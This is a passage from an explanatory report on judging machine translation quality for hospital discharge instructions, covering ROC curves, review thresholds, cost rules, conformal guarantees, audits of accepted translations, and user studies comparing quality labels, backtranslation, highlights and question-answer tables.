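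This evidence is indirect. The organizers inferred which systems were tuned, and removing any group of systems changes the comparison. They also measured how systems ranked, not how many serious errors went undetected. Still, over-optimization would produce this pattern, and Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate software with any score used in its training. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) similarly warned that its automatic scores might favor systems that used reranking. A hospital would need to ask its vendor which scores the developers had used, because it couldn't tell from the translations.

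### Making the checks more independent

One precaution is to use a judge unrelated to the translator. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), an audit of translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, used models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as judges. The translations came from other models, whose identities were hidden from the judges. This prevents a model from grading its own work, but a judge can still make the same mistakes as the translator. The judges also had three existing translations of each passage for comparison, which a hospital would not have for a new discharge page.

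Combining several judges also helps, but less than one might expect from their number. In the ORBIT study, merging three runs of the same model found 78.7% of severe errors, while merging three different models found 82.0%. Adding two more models raised that share to 84.3%, but precision on severe errors fell from 70.6% to 66.2%. Comparing the digits in the source and the translation may add more protection against a wrong dose than another language model would, because it does not rely on a model's reading of either text.

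People can catch mistakes that all the models share. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, LLM judges labeled 3,000 translations, and the author labeled 500 to check whether the judges could be trusted. A hospital could have its bilingual staff do a similar check, but the staff would need to include pages that the signals had not flagged, since an error that every model misses would be on one of those.

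## Setting a threshold and auditing what passes

A quality score protects people only if the hospital sets a threshold and sends translations that score below it to a bilingual reviewer. A higher threshold catches more of the serious errors but also sends more good translations for review, so the hospital has to decide how many false alarms it will accept for each error caught.

### The ROC curve

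To compare thresholds, a hospital needs a sample of translations that bilingual people have already checked. In *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, Garland and Berger (2026) demonstrate this comparison on ten invented segments, six of which contain an error. They sort the segments from worst score to best and try each score as the threshold, with everything at or below it going for review.

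| Threshold | Sent for review | Errors caught | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| 75 | 2 | 1 | 17% | 25% | 50% |
| 93 | 3 | 2 | 33% | 25% | 67% |
| 95 | 6 | 3 | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 99 | 8 | 5 | 83% | 75% | 63% |
| 100 | 10 | 6 | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of good segments that the signal flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. A perfect signal reaches 100% recall with no false alarms, while guessing produces a diagonal line on which the two rates are equal.

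The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen bad segment scores worse than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. In the invented sample it is 0.48, about the same as guessing. Picking segments at random would also match the precision of around 60%, because six of the ten segments contain errors.

A manager can use the table to set a review policy. A hospital that can review only 30% of its segments would set the threshold at 93, leaving 40 erroneous segments per 100. A hospital that tolerates at most 10 per 100 would need a threshold of 99 and would have to review 80% of its segments. Tied scores limit the choice of threshold. Three segments share a score of 95, so the hospital can review three segments or six, but it has no basis for picking a fourth. GEMBA's tied scores would cause the same problem on a larger scale.

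Garland and Berger then applied the method to real translations from WMT's 2023 competition. The AUC for CometKiwi ranged from 0.66 to 0.81, depending on the language pair and the translation system. These figures cover all errors, including trivial ones. For one Chinese-to-English system, 799 of the 1,177 segments counted as erroneous. The results were very similar when the researchers ignored segments with only a few minor errors, but nobody rated how harmful the remaining errors could be.

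The signal with the higher AUC is not always the better choice. On one system's translations, CometKiwi was better at finding the worst segments, while prismSrc, which had a lower AUC, was better at finding error-free ones. A hospital deciding which pages can safely skip review should compare signals at the high-recall end of the curve.

The sample has to match the hospital's own work in languages, subject, type of text and translation system. Garland and Berger suggest at least 50 segments with errors and 50 without. If only 2% of sentences contain a serious error, bilingual staff would have to check about 2,500 to find 50. Even then, if the signal flagged 40 of the 50, its true recall could plausibly be from 67% to 89%.

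### How many harmful sentences get through

To see what a ROC curve means for patients, suppose a hospital translates 10,000 sentences, and a signal flags 80% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. The table compares the results when 2% of sentences are harmful, the rate Khoong and colleagues found for Spanish, and when 8% are, the rate they found for Chinese.

| | 2% harmful | 8% harmful |
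|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentences | 200 | 800 |
| Harmful sentences flagged | 160 | 640 |
| Harmless sentences flagged | 980 | 920 |
| All flagged sentences | 1,140 | 1,560 |
| Precision | 14% | 41% |
| Harmful sentences missed | 40 | 160 |
| Harmful share of unflagged sentences | 0.45% | 1.9% |
| Chance of a harmful error in a 20-sentence document after review | 7.7% | 28% |

At the 2% rate, six of every seven flags are false alarms. The signal wrongly flags only a tenth of harmless sentences, but harmless sentences far outnumber harmful ones. Reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong may start to skim.

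The last row assumes that reviewers correct every harmful sentence they see. That leaves 40 harmful sentences in 10,000, or 0.4%. The chance that a 20-sentence document contains at least one is then 1 − 0.996²⁰, or 7.7%, compared with 33% without any review. If reviewers caught only 90% of the harmful sentences sent to them, the chance would be 10.6%.

The calculation also treats errors as independent. They may cluster, because a physician who types carelessly is likely to do so throughout a page. Fewer documents would then contain an error, but those that did would tend to contain several.

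Using the same recall for both columns is another simplification. A ROC curve does not depend on how common errors are, as long as the errors stay similar. Garland and Berger doubt that they do in translation, because a system that makes more errors probably also makes different kinds of errors. A hospital should therefore measure recall in Chinese rather than reuse the Spanish figure.

### The WMT26 test of error-free segments

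Most competitions score tools on how well they rank translations. WMT (2026) added a task in which tools must label each segment as error-free or not, without a human reference translation. The aim is to find segments that people can use or publish with no further work. A segment counts as error-free if human annotators gave it at least 85 out of 100 and marked no errors in it.

This definition is stricter than a hospital needs, because a slip in style or register disqualifies a segment just as a wrong dose does. It can also be too lenient, because WMT's annotators may miss the wrong dose, as they missed most of the severe errors in the ORBIT study. Yanishevsky and Norris (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Jury for Machine Translation Publishability Assessment*, come closer to a hospital's needs by calling a translation publishable if it has no major or critical errors. They statistically combined the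 judgments of several language models, and the combination did at least as well as the best single model in nearly every test. Further training on text from the same domain substantially raised recall in some domains.

WMT warns participants not to apply the cut-off of 85 to scores from other sources without checking that it fits, because the meaning of a score depends on the annotators and the instructions they followed. Even WMT's own older scores may not be comparable, since the 2026 annotators judged several translations of a segment together and earlier annotators followed a different procedure.

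*Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger's 2026 entry, has GPT-5.4 score each segment without listing errors. The researchers had only older annotations to tune it on, so they looked for a "robustness plateau", a range of thresholds over which performance hardly changed, rather than simply choosing the version with the best result at a single threshold. Two tools can have nearly identical ROC curves even though one performs well only at a narrow range of thresholds. A hospital that is unsure how well its sample matches its future work has the same reason to prefer the tool that works well across a wider range.

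FACET, the entry from Kim and colleagues, has no separate threshold to tune because it labels a segment error-free only when it finds no errors. Removing the consistency pass changed 0.7% of the labels. A hospital could make FACET more lenient by accepting segments with small penalties, but a total penalty of 4 could come from four trivial errors or from one that reverses the meaning.

WMT ranks the entries by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four possible outcomes:

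MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of harmful sentences flagged, FN the number missed, FP the number of false alarms, and TN the number of harmless sentences left alone. In the 2% example, the signal classifies 89.8% of sentences correctly. A signal that flagged nothing would classify about 98% correctly, even though it would miss every harmful sentence. MCC corrects for this, scoring the first signal at 0.31 and the one that flags nothing at 0.

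However, MCC doesn't account for how serious each mistake is. Suppose a second signal catches only 40% of harmful sentences but raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. Its MCC would be 0.41, higher than the first signal's 0.31, even though it would miss 120 harmful sentences instead of 40. MCC also depends on how common harmful sentences are. If 8% of sentences were harmful, the first signal's MCC would be 0.52, even with the same recall and false-alarm rate.

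WMT's page for the task listed no results as of December 4, 2026. The human annotations behind the labels are available, and *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors, 49.1% of them major, across 102,060 annotated items. Items average more than five errors each, so tools may have few error-free segments to find. However, WMT's segments are long, and each contains several sentences.

### When a review is worth its cost

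A threshold should depend on how much an error would harm the patient. Let *p* be the chance that a sentence is harmful, *H* the severity of that harm, *c* the cost of a review, and *r* the chance that the reviewer catches the error.

Using the sentence without review has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Reviewing it costs *c*, plus the harm from errors that the reviewer misses, *p* × (1 − *r*) × *H*. Review is therefore the cheaper option when

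*p* × *r* × *H* > *c*

or, put another way, when *p* is greater than *c*/(*r* × *H*).

Suppose a review costs 5, in any unit, and catches 90% of errors. If the harm would cost 500, the hospital should review any sentence with more than a 1.1% chance of being harmful. If it would cost 5,000, the cut-off falls to 0.11%. In the 2% example, 0.45% of unflagged sentences are harmful, so on average they can go out unreviewed if the harm would cost 500, but not if it would cost 5,000. The totals for all 10,000 sentences lead to the same choice.

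| Policy | Total cost if *H* = 500 | Total cost if *H* = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Review flagged sentences | 33,700 | 285,700 |
| Review everything | 60,000 | 150,000 |

The same signal is worth using to filter the less dangerous text but not the more dangerous text. Someone needs the authority to set *H*, which is a judgment about harm. For each review, *c* includes the effects of delay as well as the translator's fee. If a patient must wait hours for a reviewer, or go home with no instructions, *c* is much higher and the rule allows more unreviewed translations.

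An average can also hide differences among the unflagged sentences. Those scoring just above the threshold are probably riskier than those scoring far above it. If 2% of the sentences in the lowest-scoring band were harmful, the hospital should review that band even at the lower cost of harm.

Garland and Berger show how to find the stopping point on a ROC curve. In their example, a missed error is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and there are five good segments for every bad one. Multiplying 1/10 by 5 gives 1/2, so the hospital should keep raising the threshold as long as each extra percentage point of false alarms brings at least half a point of recall. For the assumed hospital, the required gain is 0.55 points when *H* is 500 and 0.055 when it is 5,000. They call the method an approximation because some errors do far more harm than others.

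### Turning scores into probabilities

The review rule needs a probability of harm, which a quality score does not provide. A signal is calibrated if its probabilities match how often harm occurs, so that about 1% of the sentences it gives a 1% chance of being harmful are harmful. A ROC curve does not show poor calibration because it uses only the order of the scores. If a developer halved every score, the curve would stay the same, but a physician reading the scores as probabilities would draw different conclusions.

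A hospital can calibrate a signal by grouping checked sentences by score and counting the harmful ones in each group. If 12 of 1,000 sentences scoring between 0.80 and 0.85 were harmful, the estimated rate of harm for that group would be 1.2%.

Glushkova and colleagues measure calibration for tools that give a range by comparing how often the range should contain the human rating with how often it does. If a tool's 95% ranges contain the rating 80% of the time, the gap is 15 percentage points. They average the gaps over 100 confidence levels. This average measures how reliably the ranges contain human ratings, but it doesn't measure harm.

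### What conformal methods guarantee

In *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zerva and Martins, 2023), most existing ways of attaching a range to a quality score produced ranges that were too narrow. Conformal prediction widens or narrows such ranges using translations that people have already rated. For 90% ranges, it works like this:

1. The researchers set aside about 1,000 rated translations that the tool has not trained on.
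2. For each one, they divide the gap between the predicted and the human rating by the tool's own estimate of its uncertainty.
3. They sort the 1,000 ratios and take the 901st smallest.
4. For a new translation, they multiply the tool's uncertainty by this ratio, then add the result to the predicted rating and subtract it to get the two ends of the range.

Suppose the ratio is 1.4 and the tool predicts a rating of 0.80 with an uncertainty of 0.25. The range then runs from 0.45 to 1.15. On average, at least 90% of such ranges will contain the human rating, and with 1,000 calibration examples the average is at most about 90.1%. This holds however the data are distributed and however poor the tool is, though a poor tool will produce ranges too wide to be useful.

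The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the rated and new translations is equally likely. It also holds only on average. If 2% of sentences are harmful, all of them could be among the 10% whose ranges miss the human rating. Zerva and Martins found that coverage varied with the language pair and the quality of the translation. Calibrating separately for each group evened it out, but a hospital doing this would need enough rated translations in every language.

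Conformal risk control, which *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) describes, extends the idea from ranges to the expected loss from a decision. A hospital could count a loss of 1 whenever a harmful sentence goes out unreviewed and 0 otherwise. It would then choose the most lenient threshold for which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is at most the chosen limit, where *n* is the number of checked sentences and *k* is the number of harmful ones among them that the threshold lets through. With 3,000 checked sentences, the threshold could let through at most 11 harmful ones under a limit of 0.4%, and at most two under a limit of 0.1%.

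This comes closer to what a hospital wants, but the guarantee holds only on average across the samples the hospital might have used to choose its threshold. An unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that is too lenient. The limit also applies to the rate among all sentences, including those sent for review, so the rate among accepted sentences will be somewhat higher.

*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) uses risk control to decide when to return a translation of plain-language instructions into temporal logic, a formal notation for how events must unfold over time. It notes that risk control does not supply the quality score or protect against changes in the data. If the score is a poor guide to quality, a hospital could meet a strict limit only by sending nearly everything for review. *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions* (Giovannotti, 2023) tested a related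 method on six language pairs and confirmed that it works best only when the data are exchangeable.

### Auditing accepted translations

Once the threshold is in use, reviewers see only the flagged sentences, so they can measure the signal's precision but not its recall. Bilingual staff therefore also need to check a random sample of the translations that went out unreviewed, preferably without seeing their scores.

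If a fraction *p* of accepted sentences are harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so an audit that finds no harmful sentences gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the harmful rate. To show that the rate is below the 0.11% cut-off, auditors would need to check about 2,700 sentences and find nothing harmful. Auditors who overlook one harmful error in ten would need to check about 3,000.

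For the 1.1% cut-off, finding no harmful errors in a sample of 270 accepted sentences would be enough, but the audit could easily fail by chance. In the 2% example, 0.45% of accepted sentences are harmful, well under the cut-off, yet a sample of 270 would contain no harmful sentences only about 30% of the time. With a larger sample of 1,500, the hospital could find up to nine harmful sentences and still conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1.1%. At the same 0.45% rate, this larger audit would succeed about 85% of the time.

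Audits also let the hospital estimate recall. Suppose reviewers found 160 harmful sentences among those flagged, and an audit of 1,000 of the 8,860 unflagged sentences found five more. At that rate, the signal missed about 44 harmful sentences in total, which gives a recall of 78%. Because the estimate rests on only five errors, the true figure could be from about 61% to 92%, and reporting 78% alone would hide that uncertainty.

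### When the software changes

Updates to the translation system can make both the threshold and the audits out of date. More harmful sentences may pass even when an update improves the translations overall. Suppose an update halves the number of harmful sentences in the example from 200 to 100, but the remaining errors are subtler and the signal's recall falls from 80% to 50%. The signal would then miss 50 harmful sentences instead of 40.

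The fall in recall is assumed, but Garland and Berger's results make it plausible. In Chinese-to-English translation, the scoring tool MetricX-23-QE had an AUC of 0.81 on output from the lowest-ranked of three translation systems and 0.72 on output from the highest-ranked. Garland and Berger suggest that better systems make errors that are harder to detect.

A new system may also write in a different style, which can shift its scores. FACET gave an average rank of 1.3 to machine translations that people had corrected and 13.3 to translations that people had written from scratch. Kim and colleagues cannot tell whether the translations from scratch were less polished or whether the judge penalizes wording that departs from the structure of the source. If the judge penalizes freer wording, a threshold set on literal translations would send too many good translations with freer wording for review.

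If the vendor updates only the scoring tool, the hospital can rescore its stored sample, because the bilingual judgments of those translations still hold. If the vendor updates the translation system, bilingual staff must check new output, because the old judgments apply to text that the system no longer produces. The hospital also has to know that an update has happened. Kim and colleagues ran FACET on a dated version of GPT-4.1 mini with randomness turned off, and a hospital could ask its vendor to fix the version in the same way.

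Frequent updates to the translation system may leave too little time to gather evidence. A hospital that gives translated pages to 50 patients a day in one language, with pages as long as those in the 2019 study, will translate about 9,700 sentences a month. If the system changes every month, checking 2,700 accepted sentences after each update would mean reading nearly a third of all the sentences the signal had accepted.

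## What to show the person who must decide

Pages above a risk threshold go to a bilingual reviewer, but one may not be available early in the morning. The physician must then decide whether to hand over the page, and what the screen shows can change that decision. Even an accurate signal may mislead the person who reads it, so researchers have begun to compare aids by how often people using them decide correctly.

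### Quality labels and backtranslation for physicians

The experiment by Mehandru and colleagues comes closest to the discharge page. Its 65 physicians worked in specialties from emergency medicine to psychiatry, and 45% saw patients with limited English every day. They read six real discharge instructions and judged Google Translate's Chinese versions of 28 sentences from them. For each sentence, they decided whether to give the translation to a patient who could read only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers told them to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient, so the page would serve as a written reminder.

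The physicians first judged all 28 sentences without help, then judged them again with one of two aids, which the researchers assigned at random. Thirty saw a quality label, which rated the translation as consistent with the source in meaning, as keeping most of the meaning, or as keeping only some and missing significant parts. The other 35 saw an English backtranslation, also from Google Translate.

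The researchers scored each physician by confidence-weighted accuracy. A correct decision adds the physician's confidence divided by 5, and a wrong one subtracts it. The score is the average over all sentences, as a percentage. A physician who decided correctly on 17 of the 28 sentences and always gave a confidence of 4 would score about 17%.

| Aid | Mean score without the aid | Mean score with the aid |
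|---|---|---|
| Quality label | 11.2 | 19.6 |
| Backtranslation | 7.9 | 8.6 |

The labels raised the mean score by a little over half a standard deviation (p = 0.03), while backtranslation made no significant difference. Neither group did well. Someone whose confidence was always 4 would score 19.6 by being right about 62% of the time.

This measure gives all mistakes equal weight, whether a physician withholds a harmless sentence or hands over a dangerous one. The physicians who saw backtranslations did much better on the dangerous sentences. The table shows the share of physicians who decided correctly on seven sentences that the researchers picked as examples.

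| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk of the translation | With backtranslation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting epilepsy medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Not drinking or driving on a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
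| Painkillers to avoid | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Backtranslation made physicians better at withholding bad translations, but labels made up for this by making them more willing to hand over good ones. A hospital that cares most about preventing harm would prefer backtranslation, provided that patients get help some other way when a physician withholds their translation.

### Why the labels let dangerous sentences through

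Nine of the 28 translations carried moderate or greater risk. The QE system gave two of these its best label, five its middle label and only two its worst. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) says that QE generally improved physicians' reliance in this experiment but failed to detect the most severe errors. That is a little too harsh, because the one life-threatening translation did get the worst label, and most physicians who saw the label withheld it. But the two high-risk translations both got the middle label, and about half the physicians or more were willing to give them to a patient.

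The wording of the middle label probably contributed. A busy reader could take "retains most of the meaning" as permission to use the translation, yet six of the ten translations with that label were inadequate. A physician who gave out only translations with the best label would have been right about 19 of the 28 sentences and would have stopped seven of the nine risky ones. Presenting the middle label as a reason to stop could have protected patients better, even with the same scores.

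The labels also made small differences look large. The QE system's scores ran from −1 to 1, and the middle label covered only 0.072 to 0.101. A translation scoring just below that range came with a warning about significant missing parts, while one scoring just above it came with an assurance that the meaning was consistent.

Backtranslation let physicians apply what they knew about medicine. The epilepsy sentence recommended a week of clonazepam as a "bridge", meaning short-term cover while the other medicines took effect. A human translator's English version of the Chinese contains the phrases "seizure of seizure" and "Clonazepam-am-bridge". A physician who saw anything similar in a backtranslation would realize, without knowing Chinese, that a patient could not follow it.

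The experiment has several weaknesses. Everyone judged the sentences first without an aid and then with one, and no group judged them twice without an aid, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look. The comparison between the two aids is more reliable, since both groups had that second look, but the label group scored 3.3 points higher even before seeing any labels. The QE model dates from 2021, and newer ones might assign better labels. Nearly a third of the translations carried moderate or greater risk, compared with 8% of Chinese sentences in the 2019 emergency-department study. With fewer dangerous sentences, a tendency to reject good translations would do patients more harm relative to the harm it prevented.

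### Four aids for sharing health advice

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, the team that built AskQE tested four aids on people with no medical training. They recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish, and excluded one who failed both attention checks. Each participant saw 20 sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbor or needed bilingual review first. They decided once without help, then immediately again with an aid. Each of the four groups had 18 people and used one aid throughout:

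- **Error highlights.** Colors on the Spanish text marked errors that xCOMET had predicted, with a different color for each level of severity.
- **Explanation.** A language model, Llama 3 70B, described the quality of the translation in a few English sentences.
- **Backtranslation.** Google Translate turned the Spanish back into English.
- **Question-answer table.** AskQE's questions appeared beside answers drawn from the original and from the backtranslation. Matching answers were orange and differing ones blue.

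Ten of the translations were safe to share, including five with trivial errors such as a synonym or a misspelling. The other ten needed review, mostly because the researchers had changed the meaning or left something out. The correct answers came from five bilingual people.

| Aid | Correct before the aid | Correct with the aid | Good translations accepted with the aid | Bad translations caught with the aid |
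|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% |

Every aid except the highlights improved decisions significantly. People with tables ended up with the most correct decisions, but they had also started ahead. Backtranslation produced a slightly larger gain (11.3 percentage points, compared with 10.6 for the tables), and the two aids' final results did not differ significantly.

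The highlights marked Spanish words that participants could not read. One participant called them useless because "it doesn't tell me what the highlighted translated words mean". Participants who used the highlights also reported more mental effort than the other groups did.

How useful explanations are depends on which mistakes matter most. People with explanations caught almost as many bad translations as people with tables, and more than people with backtranslations, but they also rejected more good translations. When the translation was good, the explanation changed 31 decisions from right to wrong and only 24 from wrong to right. One participant wrote that the explanation "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." This shows the weakness of explanations, since someone who takes a verdict from a language model has no way to notice when it is wrong. A table or a backtranslation at least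 lets the reader see what changed and judge whether it matters. Participants did not seem to notice this difference, since they rated all three aids equally helpful.

The ranking of the aids is less certain than the finding that some of them help. The researchers' tests comparing groups appear to treat each group's 360 decisions as independent, although only 18 people made them. The 95% ranges the researchers calculated from people's individual scores overlap, at 68% to 85% for tables and 63% to 76% for explanations, so the difference between these two aids could be due to chance.

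### From an experiment to ordinary use

Even with the best aid, people missed nearly a third of the bad translations. Without any aid, they caught 50.9% of the bad ones, about the same as chance, and accepted 73.3% of the good ones. They were biased toward sharing translations, and the aids only partly corrected this.

Half the translations in this experiment were bad, far more than people would meet in ordinary use. Suppose instead that 80 of every 1,000 were bad and people judged them as accurately as in the experiment.

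| Aid | Bad translations shared | Good translations sent for review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 246 |
| Error highlights | 36 | 227 |
| Explanation | 26 | 268 |
| Backtranslation | 30 | 179 |
| Question-answer table | 25 | 140 |

With tables, people would send 195 translations for review, and 140 of them would be fine. That is a heavy load for a hospital with few translators, though lighter than with unaided judgment. If people grew less careful because most translations were good, more bad ones would get through.

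The errors may have favored the aids that rely on backtranslation. The researchers planted them in human translations, so Google Translate had not made the mistakes it translated back into English. In everyday use, the same software often translates in both directions, so the backtranslation could hide an error in the translation, as in the warfarin example. The physician experiment is more realistic in this respect because Google Translate produced both the Chinese and the backtranslation. Physicians still caught most of the dangerous errors in the published examples.

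### How backtranslation misleads

Backtranslation can hide an error or introduce one. Oksanen describes early research in which software mistranslated the idiom "tit for tat" and then translated it back perfectly. This can happen when software replaces each word separately, because reversing the replacements restores the English phrase even if the translation is nonsense to a foreign reader. The same research found almost no correlation between automatic quality scores for the outbound translation and for the round trip. Modern software rarely translates word by word, but it can still recover the original meaning by inferring the probable intended meaning of a flawed translation.

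The opposite problem appears in an example from Mehandru and colleagues' instructions. The English sentence told a patient, "You were in the hospital because you had a loss of consciousness," and said this happened after staff placed an intravenous line. Translated into Chinese and back, it read, "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection." A physician might reject the Chinese because the English now sounds wrong and seems to describe something that keeps happening. But the software introduced the present tense when it translated the Chinese back into English. Chinese verbs do not change form to show tense, and the Chinese sentence marks the loss of consciousness as completed. The QE system gave this translation its best label, so a physician who saw both aids would have had to choose which to believe.

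A third problem is that a backtranslation may reassure the reader whether or not the translation is good. Zouhar and colleagues asked 52 English speakers to fill in web forms in Czech or Estonian, for example to make a special request to a hotel. Participants typed a message in English, saw the translation, and could reword the English until they were satisfied. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Depending on the form, they also saw one or more of a backtranslation, highlights on doubtful words, and suggested paraphrases. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian later rated the results.

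Across 2,486 completed forms, backtranslation raised confidence by about 0.6 points but did not significantly improve the translations. Confidence was only weakly correlated with quality (0.14). Suggested paraphrases also tended to raise confidence, but the translations were slightly worse when people had them.

The drafts that participants abandoned help explain why. When people had only a backtranslation to guide them, their final translations matched their final English better than earlier drafts had (by 0.33 points on a five-point scale), but their final English had also drifted from the message they were supposed to send (by 0.24 points). They had partly fixed the translation by changing the message. Sometimes this worked. The Czech translation of "I teach my son English" used the word for an Englishman, and changing "English" to "English language" corrected it. But when someone changed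 "my ID has expired" to "my ID is out of date", the Czech then meant that the card was obsolete.

These findings are compatible with the two later experiments, because Zouhar and colleagues measured the quality of the text people produced, while the later researchers measured whether people rejected bad text. Most of the Czech and Estonian translations were already good, with an average rating of 4.19 out of 5, so there was little to improve and some of the added confidence was deserved. Still, a hospital that lets physicians reword instructions until the backtranslation looks right should also have them reread the final English, because a smoother sentence may have lost a condition or a warning.

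Readers can also miss lost content when the source text is in front of them. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 English speakers an English text beside what looked like its translation into Chinese and back but was really a paraphrase. One paraphrase was easy to read but dropped much of the content, and the other kept more of it. When the source was a simple story, people rated the more faithful paraphrase 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale. When the source was a passage by Marcus Aurelius with sentences averaging 72 words, the difference was 0.02 points, although the easier paraphrase shared only 14% of its content words with the source and the more faithful one shared 45%.

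The two kinds of source differed in style and subject as well as difficulty, and Mao and colleagues asked participants to rate quality rather than make decisions. They also tested the two versions in separate periods, so the participants may have differed in other ways. Even so, the result suggests that a hospital should display backtranslations one short sentence at a time. A physician comparing two long paragraphs could overlook a "not" that is missing from one.

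### Whether a flag helps those who can investigate it

One explanation for the failure of error highlights is that a monolingual user can only trust or ignore them, while someone who reads both languages can check a highlighted word and keep or correct it. If this is right, highlights should work better for professional translators.

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied 42 professional translators, 24 of whom corrected machine translations in the main experiment. They worked from English into Italian or Dutch on medical abstracts and social media posts. Some saw no highlights, while others saw highlights from xCOMET, highlights based on the translation software's own uncertainty, or highlights of phrases that at least two of three other professionals had changed. The researchers also planted 13 critical errors, such as swapped numbers and a missing negation.

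| Highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors that translators edited |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% |
| xCOMET | 62% | 60% |
| Software's own uncertainty | 100% | 60% |
| Other professionals' changes | 65% | 63% |

The gain of 16 to 19 percentage points fits the explanation. *Should I Share this Translation?* also used highlights from xCOMET, and the share of bad translations that people caught rose by only about seven percentage points after seeing them. The comparison is loose because the tasks and errors differed and only six translators worked with each kind of highlight.

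However, a person who can investigate a flag may not do so successfully. The uncertainty highlights covered all 13 planted errors in both languages, yet translators left 40% of them unedited. In one medical abstract, the researchers deleted the "no" from a statement that there were no significant differences. Half the translators without highlights repaired it, but only a third of those with uncertainty highlights did, although the error was highlighted in both languages.

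False alarms are a likely reason, since translators changed only about a quarter of the text that xCOMET had highlighted. One described the highlights as "more of an eye distraction", and some said they stopped paying attention to them. Highlights did not consistently make people work faster. Most translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, though results on the planted errors suggest that some were mistaken. Better highlights may not solve the problem, since those based on other professionals' changes helped only slightly more than the automatic ones.

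Results from people who received translations, rather than sent them, fit the explanation less well. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026), 45 people worked with English translations of spoken French. For each of 16 passages, they could accept the translation or spend points to have a professional retranslate individual sentences. A question-answering program then answered a question using the resulting text. Participants earned points if the answer was correct and lost points if an error they had left in made it wrong.

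| Aid | Questions answered correctly | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcript of the French | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Error highlights | 70.0% | 38.5 |

Highlights led to the most correct answers but the lowest score, because people often lost points by requesting a new translation of anything highlighted. Fluent French speakers could have checked the highlighted text by listening to the recording. Yet they scored 43 on average with highlights and 71 without, while their share of correct answers was about the same, so the retranslations brought them no benefit. People with only basic French did slightly better with highlights than without.

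These subgroups had only four or five people each, so the pattern may be chance. Han and colleagues also generated the highlights from a correct transcript, which an ordinary user would not have. The low score also reflects the penalty they set for a retranslation. In a hospital, a missed error can do far more harm than a review, so an aid that makes people request too many reviews might still be the better choice.

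Together, these experiments support a narrower version of the explanation. An aid helps when it gives people evidence they can read and they actually read it. Backtranslations and question-answer tables put the evidence in the monolingual user's own language, while highlights on Spanish or Chinese words do not. Even bilingual readers may follow highlights without question or ignore them.

### Combining aids on the physician's screen

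Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining quality estimates with backtranslation, since each helped with a different kind of decision, but nobody in their experiment saw both. Zouhar and colleagues tested combinations of aids. Average confidence was 4.15 when people had only a backtranslation and 3.71 when they also had word highlights, while the quality of the translations was almost the same. A second aid may therefore reduce the confidence that a backtranslation gives people. It may also reduce their confidence in good translations, as it did in this study, where the highlights came from a weak model.

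A hospital could use the quality score in the background to send pages for review, and show the physician a backtranslation and any answers that differ. A person may be better than software at comparing the backtranslation with the original. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, software compared backtranslations with the original Pali and caught 139 major errors when a fifth of the translations could go for review. A simpler score that needed no backtranslation caught 147. The software could measure how much the wording had changed, but a physician can also tell whether a change would affect the patient.

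In a survey after the experiment, the physicians most often asked for other aids, namely a yes-or-no verdict on the translation, an explanation of where the errors were, and categories of error relevant to medicine. A verdict would be quick to read, but it would have the same weakness as the quality labels and the language model's explanations. Hospitals should be wary of choosing an aid because its users like it. Physicians shown quality labels were more confident about using that system at work (2.6 out of 5) than physicians shown backtranslations were about using Google Translate (1.6). The second group may have been less confident because the backtranslations had shown them more of the errors.

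None of these experiments tested aids built on the language models of 2026. In the ORBIT study, such models were much better at finding severe errors than xCOMET, the tool behind most of the highlights. Explanations from better models would presumably contain fewer mistakes, but the wrong ones might be more persuasive. A hospital would therefore need to test physicians' decisions again rather than assume that a more accurate model makes a safer aid.

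### Aids for the patient

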